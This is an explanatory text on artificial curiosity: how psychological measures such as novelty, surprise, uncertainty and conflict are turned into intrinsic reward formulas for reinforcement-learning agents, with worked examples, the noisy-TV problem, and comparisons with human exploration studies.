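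The lotteries are the hardest result for Ten and colleagues to explain. People could see how many marbles of each color were in the vase, so learning the result of one draw could not help them predict another. They still waited to see the result, and did so more often when it was more uncertain. A defender could reply that uncertainty usually means there is something to learn, and that people respond to it even when there is nothing they can use again. If so, the effect of uncertainty should weaken over the 200 or so draws each person saw. If it stayed just as strong, that would be evidence that people want uncertainty resolved whether or not what they learn is useful later.

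## How the stimuli of curiosity are built into artificial agents

To make an agent respond to novelty or surprise, a programmer has to choose a quantity that the agent can calculate from its own experience, such as how many times it has visited a room. Several quantities can represent the same psychological property, and an agent can behave quite differently depending on which one the programmer chooses.

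### From stimulus to curiosity in two steps

Wu and Miao (2013), in *Curiosity*, surveyed programs that simulate curiosity, and Wu's later book divides the calculation into two steps: the program measures a stimulus by one or more of Berlyne's collative variables, then converts the measurement into a level of curiosity. The simplest programs use the measurement itself as the level of curiosity, so the most novel object arouses the most curiosity. Other programs follow the Wundt curve, in which curiosity rises with the measurement at first but falls when the measurement gets too high.

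Wu describes the rising side of the curve as avoiding boredom and the falling side as avoiding anxiety, and sorts the early programs accordingly:

| Variable | Programs that avoid boredom and anxiety | Programs that avoid only boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Dissimilarity, converted by a Wundt curve | Dissimilarity, sometimes combined with rarity |
| Surprise | Information gain; a betting game between two agents | Prediction error; improbability |
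| Uncertainty | None | Entropy |
| Change | Attention that moves toward recent changes | None |
| Complexity | Improvement in prediction or compression | None |

Information gain and improvement don't need a separate Wundt curve, because they are low both for things the program can already predict and for things it cannot learn to predict.

The design researchers Saunders and Gero wrote the curve into their programs explicitly. The program in *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) searched for novel patterns among those a simulated Spirograph could draw, and the one in *Designing for Interest and Novelty* (2001) explored how crowds affect the performance of doorways. According to Wu, their agent stores its past designs in a neural network that groups similar ones together, and a new design is novel to the extent that it is not typical of any group. The agent then calculates curiosity as the difference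 between two S-shaped curves:

reward = R / (1 + e^(−a(novelty − r)))

punishment = P / (1 + e^(−b(novelty − s)))

curiosity = reward − punishment

R and P are the highest possible reward and punishment, a and b set how steeply the curves rise, and r and s set where they rise. For example, R and P could both be 1, a and b could both be 10, and r and s could be 0.3 and 0.7.

| Novelty | Reward | Punishment | Curiosity |
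|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Wu describes the thresholds as the lowest novelty that produces reward or punishment, but an S-shaped curve has no sharp starting point. At a novelty of 0.3, the reward is already half its maximum.

With these settings, curiosity never drops below zero, so the agent would lose interest in a very strange design without avoiding it. Raising the maximum punishment from 1 to 1.5 lowers curiosity to −0.32 at a novelty of 0.9, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the design. The resulting curve is closer to Wundt's original. Berlyne's theory does not specify any of the six numbers, so the designer has to choose them.

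Later programmers used the Wundt curve to train characters in computer games. In *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, a character calculates novelty from habituation, the fading of a response as a stimulus repeats. It uses the curve to convert novelty into interest, which serves as its reward for learning. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compares novelty seeking with three other sources of motivation on a Lego robot.

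### Novelty

Counting visits is the simplest way to measure novelty. Sun and colleagues list two rewards for an agent that has already taken a certain action in a certain state N times. Leaving out the weight that the designer puts on exploration, they are:

reward = 1/√N  or  reward = 1/(1 + N)

After four visits, the first reward is 0.5 and the second is 0.2. After a hundred, the first is 0.1 and the second is about 0.01, so an agent with the second reward stops returning sooner.

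A related rule for choosing among options such as slot machines adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to the estimated value of each option, where t is the total number of choices so far and N is the number of times that option has been tried. An option tried 10 times in 100 choices has a bonus of 0.96. If it has still been tried only 10 times after 10,000 choices, its bonus is 1.36. The growing bonus leads the agent back to options it has neglected, which roughly reflects Berlyne's idea that things become more novel when we have not met them for a while.

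Counting breaks down when hardly any state occurs twice. In a video game, moving one cloud by one pixel makes a new image. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which an agent can calculate from any model that assigns probabilities to images:

pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives an image before the agent sees it, and p′ is the probability it gives the image immediately afterward. If the model records frequencies, an image seen 5 times in 500 has p = 5/500 and p′ = 6/501, and the formula gives exactly 5.

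A model that treats similar images alike can also give a pseudo-count to an image it has never seen. If the model gives an image a probability of 0.02, and training on it once raises that to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is 19.6, because a model that hardly changes behaves as if it had already been trained on the image many times. The researchers made the reward proportional to 1/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), which is 0.72 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. The 0.01 keeps the reward finite when the pseudo-count is zero. Pseudo-counts take account of similarity as well as frequency, which is the only one of Berlyne's criteria that plain counts use.

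*Random network distillation* measures novelty without estimating probabilities. It uses two neural networks that turn each image into a list of numbers. One has random settings that never change. The other learns to reproduce the fixed network's output for the images the agent encounters. The reward is the remaining error:

reward = |output of the trained network − output of the fixed network|²

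The numbers are arbitrary, but the trained network can usually match them only for images like those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image.

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (Meng and Cui, 2026) groups random network distillation with rewards for prediction error, because it also trains a network and measures the network's mistakes. But the network predicts a fixed property of the current image, not what will happen next. An agent that has watched thousands of coin tosses still cannot predict the next one, yet random network distillation gives it almost no reward because it has already seen heads and tails many times.

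A later agent, NGU, combined novelty within its current attempt at a game with novelty over all its attempts. This resembles Berlyne's distinction between short-term and long-term novelty.

### Surprise

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for actions that led to large prediction errors. The reward has the form:

reward = |predicted next state − actual next state|²

The reward depends on how the program describes a state. If it predicts every pixel of an image, it may get more reward from moving clouds than from opening a door. Pathak and colleagues' *intrinsic curiosity module* instead predicts a short list of features. It learns which features to use by inferring the agent's action from the images before and after it. Clouds do not help with this inference, so the features tend to leave them out. If the module predicts feature values of 3 and 1 and the next image has values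 of 1 and 2, the squared error is 4 + 1 = 5.

Sun and colleagues report that an agent with this module learned to explore the games Super Mario Bros. and VizDoom from images, even without a reward from the game.

An earlier program by Chentanez and colleagues rewarded its agent only for noticeable events, such as a light or music coming on. The reward was proportional to 1 − P, where P was the probability the agent had given the event. Events with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would therefore earn almost the same reward, since 1 − P is 0.99 for the first and 0.9999 for the second. A reward proportional to surprisal would be twice as large for the rarer event, because the surprisals are 6.6 and 13.3 bits.

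Sun and colleagues classify the 1 − P reward as incongruity. But the reward depends on how events follow one another, while in Berlyne's drawings of animals with mismatched parts, the incongruous elements appear together in a single picture.

### Uncertainty

Macedo and Cardoso rewarded a program for both novelty and uncertainty as it explored unknown surroundings. The program described each object by a code. An object's novelty was the number of places where its code differed from the closest match among previously encountered objects. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two places. The program measured uncertainty as the entropy of the object's still unknown properties. If a distant building is equally likely to be a house, a church or a school, the entropy is 1.58 bits.

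Wu explains that the program calculated novelty only from an object's known parts and entropy only from its unknown parts. It then combined the two and went to the object with the highest total.

An agent rewarded for entropy may go to things it cannot learn much about. Other programs therefore use information gain as the reward:

reward = Σ after × log₂(after / before)

This is the formula for Bayesian surprise with the prior and posterior beliefs swapped. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, seeing one head gives a reward of 0.53 bits, compared with a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits.

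An agent that uses a large neural network cannot usually calculate information gain exactly, because it would have to track its beliefs about every setting in the network. Houthooft and colleagues' program VIME uses an approximation. Another approach is to train several models on the agent's experience and reward *disagreement* among their predictions:

reward = average of |one model's prediction − the models' mean prediction|²

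If three models predict that a ball will land 2, 5 and 8 meters away, their mean is 5 and the disagreement is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. If all three predict 5 meters, the disagreement is zero, even if the ball lands at 9 meters. An agent can therefore calculate disagreement before it sees the outcome and use it to plan where to go.

In their survey, Sun and colleagues express disagreement as the models' average squared error, but the two are equal only when the mean prediction is right. If three models predict that a ball will land at 2, 5 and 8 meters and it lands at 9, their average squared error is 22. Disagreement accounts for 6 of this, and the squared error of the mean prediction accounts for the other 16.

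Sekar and colleagues' program Plan2Explore used disagreement to build a general model of its surroundings before it had any task. It could then use this model to adapt quickly when the researchers gave it tasks such as walking or balancing. Sun and colleagues report a theoretical result that seeking this kind of disagreement approximately maximizes information gain.

### Progress and change

Schmidhuber soon replaced the reward for prediction error with one for reducing it:

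reward = earlier error − recent error

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error can get that reward without learning anything if it compares successive moments. Suppose its error is 0.5 when it watches random static and 0 when it faces a blank wall. Each time it turns from the static to the wall, its error falls by 0.5 and it is rewarded. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot avoided this by grouping similar situations and comparing errors only within each group. Its error stays at 0.5 for the static and 0 for the wall, so it gets no reward from either.

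In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the idea from prediction to *compression*, which means storing the same information in fewer bits:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose an agent sees a sequence of 1,000 letters in which AAAB repeats. If it knows only how often each letter occurs, it needs about 811 bits to store the sequence. If it then discovers the pattern and can store the rule in 50 bits, its reward is the roughly 761 bits it saves. A random sequence with the same proportions of A and B would still need about 811 bits, so the agent would get no reward.

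Wu classifies both kinds of progress as complexity. This makes some sense, because a pattern seems simpler to an observer who has learned to compress it. But the agent gets its reward for learning to describe the world more simply, not for finding something complex.

Campero and colleagues' program AMIGo uses complexity more directly. One part sets goals and a second learns to reach them. The first part earns a reward when the second takes at least a certain number of steps to reach a goal, and a penalty when it takes fewer. The required number rises as the second part improves, so the goals get harder.

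Raileanu and Rocktäschel's program RIDE rewards an agent for changes in its surroundings. The reward is the size of the change divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has reached the new state in its current attempt. If switching on a lamp produces a change of size 3, the reward is 3 the first time the agent lights the room and 1.5 the fourth time. Without the division, the agent could keep earning the full reward by switching the lamp on and off.

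### Whether disagreement is conflict

Wu's general model of a curious agent includes conflict, but the table of existing programs has no category for it. Berlyne suspected that novelty, uncertainty and complexity arouse curiosity through conflict. If he was right, programmers had built in variables that lead to conflict but had left out conflict itself.

Disagreement among models could be the same thing as conflict. The models' predictions exclude one another, since a ball, for example, can land in only one place. Like Berlyne's conflict, disagreement between two predictions is greatest when they have equal support. It also rises with the distance between the predictions, which is one way to measure their incompatibility, a factor that the strength-times-entropy formula for conflict omits.

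However, disagreement, measured as the variance of the models' predictions, can fall as the number of rival predictions rises. If half the models predict 0 and half predict 10, the variance is 25. If the models are evenly split among 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the variance falls to 12.5, even though entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.32 bits.

Disagreement differs from Berlyne's conflict mainly because it ignores how strongly each model supports its prediction. Models with no experience of a place may make very different guesses about it, and the agent will tend to go there. By Berlyne's account, weak guesses produce little conflict, so disagreement is closer to uncertainty. A designer could bring it closer to conflict by giving confident predictions more weight.

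Some programs outside reinforcement learning do calculate conflict. They compare the strengths a and b of two competing responses:

conflict = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

This formula also measures how evenly matched the responses are and ignores how strong they are. It gives a conflict of 0.94 both for strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and for strengths of 0.09 and 0.08.

Wu suggests a reason to keep conflict separate from novelty. A person usually responds to something novel by observing it, and to a conflict by thinking of ways to resolve it. A program that adds novelty and conflict into one reward may learn that a situation is worth returning to, but not whether to observe it again or think about how to resolve a conflict.

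### The missing half of the Wundt curve

Sun and colleagues point out that most artificial curiosity rewards correspond only to the rising half of the Wundt curve. The more novel or surprising a state is, the more reward the agent gets. Whether leaving out the falling half is a loss depends on why people's curiosity sometimes peaks at intermediate levels. If it peaks there because people seek what they can learn, rewarding an agent for learning progress should produce the same peak without programming the curve in.

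Rewards for raw novelty or prediction error don't fall when novelty or error becomes very high, so they can attract an agent to pure noise, which is called the noisy-TV problem. A reward that follows the Wundt curve, rising with novelty and then falling, could discourage this, but it would also discourage the agent from approaching very novel things that it could learn quickly.

Avoiding strong stimulation may also protect an agent. Wu notes that a robot that learns by bumping into objects can damage itself. Designers who work only with simulated agents can ignore this danger, which may be one reason the falling half of the curve is rare.

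Many of the systems described above used one main signal. Meng and Cui's 2026 agent combines two, because each has a weakness. An agent that seeks prediction error may never lose interest in something unpredictable, while one that seeks rarity may move on before it has learned enough. Their intrinsic reward is:

reward = (1 − α) × novelty + α × surprise

novelty = −ln(current density / baseline density)

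surprise = ln(1 + error / average error)

Density measures how often the agent has taken similar actions in similar states, and the baseline comes from its early exploration. An action ten times rarer than in the baseline has a novelty of 2.30. If its error is also three times the average, its surprise is 1.39, and with α at 0.5 the reward is 1.84.

The logarithm limits the influence of very large errors, but the reward still rises with the error. An error 300 times the average gives a surprise of 5.71, only about four times as much as an error three times the average. The combined agent explored more efficiently than the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation in one simulated task, but was not uniformly better in another.

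Meng and Cui observe that most artificial curiosity resembles diversive curiosity. The agent tries to cover many different states. It does not usually start with a question and look for the answer, though researchers are working on agents that do.

### Recommendation and classification

Designers of recommendation systems have kept more of Berlyne's theory, since they are trying to predict what a person will be curious about. One music recommender in Sun and colleagues' survey measures novelty by all three of Berlyne's criteria: how often the listener has played a song or its artist, how recently, and how much the song differs from others the listener has played. It then fits a separate curve for each listener to estimate how much novelty that person likes.

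Another recommender combines novelty with conflict between friends' good and bad ratings, and passes the result through reward and aversion curves like those of Saunders and Gero.

A health news recommender called LuckyFind looks for articles with unlikely combinations of topics. It measures them by:

surprise = −log₂[p(both topics) / (p(one topic) × p(the other))]

If two topics each appear in 10 percent of articles, we would expect 1 percent of articles to contain both by chance. If only 1 in 800 does, an article containing both has a surprise of 3 bits. Sun and colleagues call this measure "surprise", but it matches Berlyne's incongruity better than the 1 − P reward does, because seemingly incompatible parts appear together.

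Wu and Miao also used novelty, uncertainty, conflict and surprise in a *classifier*, a program that sorts examples into categories. Theirs is a small neural network that changes its own size. When an example is novel and the network makes an uncertain, wrong prediction, it adds a unit. When the example is familiar but the network rates two categories almost equally and picks the wrong one, it removes a unit that contributed to the mistake. Otherwise, it only adjusts its existing settings. Calling this program "curious" is unusual, since it does not choose which examples it sees.

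Wu reports that the curious classifier outperformed three others on every problem with several categories. The results for identifying types of glass only partly support this. The curious classifier did best when each type of glass counted equally, but it classified 80.95 percent of all samples correctly, compared with 82.86 percent for the best of the other three.

On a test of iris flowers, the curious classifier scored 99.05 percent and the best competing classifier 98.10, a difference of one flower out of 105. Wu credits curiosity for the improvements. But the new classifier also placed its added units according to the data instead of at random, and the comparisons do not separate the effect of this change from the effect of the four variables.

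### Whether the psychological labels matter

The argument for borrowing designs from psychology is that Berlyne's theory gives programmers a clear definition of intrinsic motivation and a list of possible designs. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. A robot that seeks surprising sensor readings fits this definition, but one that seeks a charging station because it needs power does not.

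Berlyne had already pointed out that the collative variables are closely linked to information theory, so expressing them as formulas does not distort his idea.

Oudeyer and Kaplan use this definition to sort possible rewards into three groups, depending on whether they compare the world with the agent's predictions, the agent's results with its goals, or simultaneous sensor readings with one another. They found that researchers had not yet tried many of these rewards, so the underlying theory can suggest new designs to engineers even if it is wrong about people.

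One objection is that researchers often add psychological labels to formulas that do not need them. Count-based rewards, for example, also follow from the mathematics of choosing among uncertain options. Researchers also apply the labels inconsistently. Wu classifies information gain as surprise, while Sun and colleagues classify it as uncertainty. If the labels described different mechanisms, we would expect researchers to agree on which one a formula represents.

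Some of the rewards Sun and colleagues include under uncertainty have opposite effects. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning method, rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions unpredictable. SMiRL rewards an agent for staying in states it considers probable. This can help a robot keep its balance, but a person who preferred the most familiar situations would not normally seem curious.

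Sun and colleagues even suggest that ordinary classifiers that reduce entropy or squared error are "approximately" driven by curiosity. By that standard, most programs that learn from examples would be curious, and calling one of them curious would do little to distinguish it from the rest.

The formulas therefore work better as definitions of what to measure than as evidence that agents and people share a mechanism. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable benchmark exists for comparing artificial and human curiosity. One way to compare them is to test which reward best predicts people's behavior, as Xu and colleagues did with their hidden-image task. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo similarly used a reinforcement learning model to separate the effects of surprise and different kinds of uncertainty on people's curiosity.

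## Which signals lead an agent to learn

An agent can collect a lot of reward for novelty or surprise without learning anything. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error explores a house where a television shows random static. It soon learns to predict the walls and doors, which then stop earning it reward. It never learns to predict the static, so it ends up in front of the television.

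### Surprise with and without information

Expected surprisal has two parts, which Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use to work out what an agent should seek:

expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible randomness

Irreducible randomness is the surprisal that would remain if the agent knew all the rules governing its surroundings. The table shows the average totals for three coins, each tossed 100 times.

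| What the agent knows about the coin | Surprisal | Irreducible randomness | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| It lands heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time | 47.9 bits | 46.9 bits | 1 bit |
| It has either two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that seeks surprise prefers the fair coin, because every toss gives 1 bit of surprise, even though the agent learns nothing from it. The first toss of the third coin also gives 1 bit, but it reveals everything about the coin, so the other 99 tosses give no surprise. An agent that seeks information would toss the third coin once and move on.

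An agent that seeks novelty would eventually leave all three coins, but it could keep watching a television indefinitely if the television never repeated a picture.

Randomness is only one reason an agent's predictions fail. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists three others: too little training data, a model that cannot represent the true rule, and the way the model learns. More experience reliably fixes only the lack of data. For example, the digits of pi follow an exact rule, but a simple model would predict them no better than random digits.

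### Prediction error on a large scale

Prediction error worked surprisingly well as a reward in a large test. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them a score or telling them when a game had ended. The agents predicted features of the next image, and their only reward was the error in those predictions. They scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games when the features were learned by inferring the agent's own actions, and in 70 percent when the features came from a fixed random network. In a longer run, an agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. and defeated some of the bosses.

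In the game Breakout, an agent that seeks prediction error can score well without seeing the score. Each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange for players to meet new things as they make progress, so curiosity leads toward a high score. This result depends partly on how games are designed. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

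The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last. Agents given only this reward never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although some still reached the reward consistently after long training.

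The learned features would filter out moving clouds, which the agent could not affect, but they did not filter out this television, because the agent could change the picture by changing the channel. However, it could not learn to predict which picture would come next.

### Rewarding only explainable surprise

A direct remedy is to estimate how much error will always remain and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, from 2021, took this approach, and Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, develop another version:

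reward = current error − error expected once the model has finished learning

Suppose the agent's prediction error is 5 for both a flickering lamp and an unfamiliar lock, and its reward is the current error minus the expected final error. If the lamp flickers at random, the expected final error is also 5, so the reward is 0. If the agent can learn to predict the lock with an error of 1, the reward is 4. Using prediction error alone as the reward is the special case in which the final error is always assumed to be zero, as it would be in a world without randomness.

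The agent estimates the final error with a second network, called a critic. The critic has an easier task than the main model, since it needs to learn only how predictable something is, not what will happen. The estimate also includes errors that the main model is too simple to eliminate, so the agent should ignore the digits of pi as well as the static.

In a simulated grid with both predictable and random squares, Bhaskara and Wang's agent learned faster and ended with a more accurate model than agents rewarded according to prediction error, rarity of visits or random network distillation. The grid was deliberately simple, which makes the comparison fair but leaves open how well the method works with images. Early in training, the critic could also misclassify something hard but learnable as random, because it learns from the errors that remain just after each update, and these are high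 at first for anything difficult.

Furutanpey and Dustdar reward information gain and add a penalty for randomness, so that an agent explores until it understands a place and then prefers predictable outcomes. They tested their agent, PRIME, in two small worlds. In one, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random. In the other, it has to find the exit of a fixed maze. The table shows averages over 15 runs. The maze column gives each method's best success rate over 20 consecutive episodes.

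| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMIRL, which seeks probable states | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, whereas SMIRL failed in the maze and disagreement failed with the butterflies. But random network distillation, a simple novelty reward, was nearly as good as PRIME with the butterflies and better in the maze. PRIME was also closer to a novelty seeker than its theory suggests, because its measure of disagreement shrank almost to zero and in practice it estimated information gain by counting visits.

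By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4 percent of episodes. We should expect this from an agent that seeks information, since a maze it has learned offers no new information. A designer who wants the agent to keep using the exit has to add a reward for doing so.

### The alarm and the display

Even a perfect agent can miss the most informative action if it pursues the wrong reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a machine whose alarm may ring once, at an unpredictable moment, or never. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing digits that the agent controls and random colors. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

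Inspection is the better way to learn. The agent already knows how the display works, so it could make up a realistic record of play by choosing digits and tossing a coin for the colors. An agent that chose play could not work out what the inspection would have shown, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later.

Several common rewards nevertheless favor play:

- **Counts.** The display keeps producing a variety of symbols, while an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros. If the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more, play always wins.
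- **Surprise.** The first observation carries 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. With inspection, 1 of those bits is information about the alarm, and with play neither is. After that, the random colors pay the playing agent another bit each time the display changes.
- **Empowerment.** This is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes next. The display gives the agent a choice of two digits, so it provides 1 bit of empowerment whenever it is on.

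Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its outcome. An agent that can reliably go through any of four doors has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent that slides in a random direction whatever it does has none. Unlike surprise, empowerment does not reward pure noise, but it rewards control even over things the agent already understands.

An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection if it has a deadline or values early rewards more than late ones, and otherwise has no preference. In the example, the agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The entropy of these beliefs is 2 bits. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately, and listening afterwards provides the second bit on average. Listening alone also approaches an average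 of 2 bits, because after ten silent opportunities the chance that the alarm will still ring is only about 1 in 1,000.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot happen when the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent gives each one some probability, and the agent values late information as much as early information. The more informative way of acting then always has the higher total information gain. The guarantee needs further conditions when there are infinitely many possible worlds.

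Valuing early information more helps with the alarm but could do harm elsewhere. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent, 2 bits that arrive after ten steps are worth only 0.7 bits now, so an agent would choose 1 bit immediately over them and learn less.

How an agent measures changes in its beliefs also matters. In another example, the agent can either learn four unknown bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible worlds.

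| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The third reward encourages an agent to learn less, because it is larger for several small changes of belief than for one large change. Information gain doesn't have this bias, because its total depends only on the agent's initial beliefs and how certain they become on average.

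These results apply to agents that already maximize their reward perfectly. A real agent would probably try both modes during training and could learn the answer that way. The choice in the example is also irreversible; an agent that could inspect later would lose less by playing first. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that never prefers a less informative policy, but no algorithm can compute it in every case. In a planning test, a simplified version of the score did better than the squared-change reward in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, but an earlier version had not beaten that reward in any comparison. For now, the score is more useful as a standard for judging rewards than as a reward.

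### Combining signals

Each signal has its own weakness, so researchers have tried adding them together. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a grid with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent that sought information explored most thoroughly, but it kept stepping onto the ice and often died by sliding into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never left its starting place.

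An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than agents rewarded for only one of the two. Empowerment is low on ice, where the agent cannot control its movements, so this agent avoided ice once it had learned what ice does. Combining the rewards helped less with a more sophisticated agent that had to learn from images.

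The agent can learn the probability of sliding each way on the ice, so the ice isn't quite a noisy TV. But learning probabilities from random outcomes is slow, and every extra step is dangerous. Information gain doesn't account for this time or danger.

*Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) adds novelty and surprise together into one score. Its agents learned to control simulated bodies from images, for example to make a two-legged figure walk. They used the score both as an extra reward and to choose which past experiences to learn from again. Using the score only to choose experiences improved on the other methods in four of five tasks, and also using it as a reward gave the best results overall.

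In most tasks, choosing experiences by novelty alone worked better than choosing them by surprise alone, and rewarding surprise made a running robot perform worse. These agents also received a reward for the task, so the experiment shows that the signals can speed up learning of a task, but not that they would lead an agent to learn without that reward.

Combining novelty and surprise does not necessarily solve the noisy-TV problem. The agent in *Beyond Surprise* (2023) earns reward for surprises that are unlike its earlier surprises. In a maze where agents could watch a noisy television at any time, adding this reward improved the performance of random network distillation by about 25 percent. Watching television still earned the agent more intrinsic reward than anything else, and the agent only narrowly outperformed one with no intrinsic reward.

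### People and agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had adults, children and artificial agents play Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. People played for up to 20 minutes without a visible score or instructions about the game's goals, while the agents trained for a million steps. Adults still explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures, including how much of the map they saw and how many achievements they unlocked.

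Some of this gap must come from knowledge, since an adult already knows that trees provide wood. To look for differences in motivation, the researchers calculated how highly each player's behavior would have scored on three intrinsic rewards. People who unlocked more achievements tended to visit a greater variety of situations and have more empowerment. Information gain was not reliably related to how many achievements a player unlocked.

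The evidence against information gain is weaker than it seems, because the researchers estimated information gain by counting how often a player had tried each action in each situation. A player who tried many useless actions would score highly while learning little. The link with empowerment could also run the other way, since a player who has made a pickaxe can do more things, whether or not they were seeking control.

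For both people and agents, the variety of situations rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may guide exploration better early on, and control later. This fits the finding that the agent that sought only empowerment never left its starting place, since an agent has to find out what it can control before it can seek more control.

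### Whether people are drawn to randomness

People soon tire of static, and adults in the hide-and-seek game avoided the character whose hiding places they could not learn to predict. But a television with many channels may distract people more. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people moved among images by clicking disks, much as in the earlier search for a hidden image. One disk led off the path into a set of 50 images. Each of these had three disks below it. Two led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

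Participants had to find a goal image five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had arranged for each participant to keep finding the same one. Some kept finding the 2-franc goal, so they had good reason to look for a better one. Others kept finding the 4-franc goal and had nothing to gain by looking further.

People who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time among the random images, and their searches did not get shorter from the second to the fifth. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random images. Most participants could draw much of the route to the goal afterward, and 30 of the 57 drew all of it, so getting lost alone does not explain these visits.

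The researchers compared models in which people seek novelty, surprise or information gain with a model that has no intrinsic reward. Novelty explained the choices best, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40 percent of clicks in the first search and more than 60 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent by chance. An agent seeking information would have lost interest in the random images as it learned that their order had no pattern.

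Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this behavior to endless scrolling on social media. Their random images differed from static because each click could bring up a picture the person had rarely or never seen. That may explain the apparent conflict with hide-and-seek, where the unpredictable character kept reappearing behind the same hedge. People may be drawn to randomness when its results look new but resist it when they look alike, as we would expect if they seek novelty.

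The 2-franc group's behavior is weak evidence of an attraction to randomness, since people who had not seen all 50 images could reasonably hope that an unseen one led to a better goal. The 4-franc group's behavior is better evidence, and the study may understate how much that group explored. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, and three of the four were in the 4-franc group. But all the participants were doing a paid task, so they might not behave the same way out of curiosity alone.

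### The case for simple rewards

Novelty and surprise can be good substitutes for information gain. In a world without randomness, expected surprisal and information gain are equal. They also rank places in the same order if every place is equally random. Suppose one room offers 1 bit of information, another offers 0.2 bits, and each has 3 bits of irreducible randomness. Their expected surprisals are 4 and 3.2 bits, so an agent that seeks surprise chooses the more informative room. It would choose the other only if that room were much more random, for example with 5 bits of randomness and an expected surprisal of 5.2. Furutanpey and Dustdar similarly explain why random network distillation succeeded in their two worlds, where randomness was spread fairly evenly.

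Furutanpey and Dustdar cite a result by Bellemare and colleagues that information gain can be no larger than about 1 divided by the pseudo-count. An agent that has met something a thousand times therefore has little left to learn from it, which justifies a low count-based reward. But there may also be nothing to learn from a rare thing, such as a new picture on a random channel.

Simple rewards also take much less computation. A count requires only one number for each state, and prediction error requires only one model. Measuring disagreement means training several models, which Bhaskara and Wang describe as substantially more computationally demanding, and calculating information gain exactly means keeping track of every possible world. With a fixed amount of computation, an agent with a crude reward could get far more experience than one with an ideal reward.

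The best signal also depends on what the agent is meant to learn. Xu and colleagues point out that novelty leads people toward places they have seldom visited, even when they are sure how to get there. This helps in finding a hidden goal, but is less useful for making an accurate map. In a 2023 review, Modirshanechi and colleagues likewise report that novelty explains human exploration best in some tasks, and information gain or learning progress in others. They suggest that people could have several such motives at once and weight them differently in different tasks.

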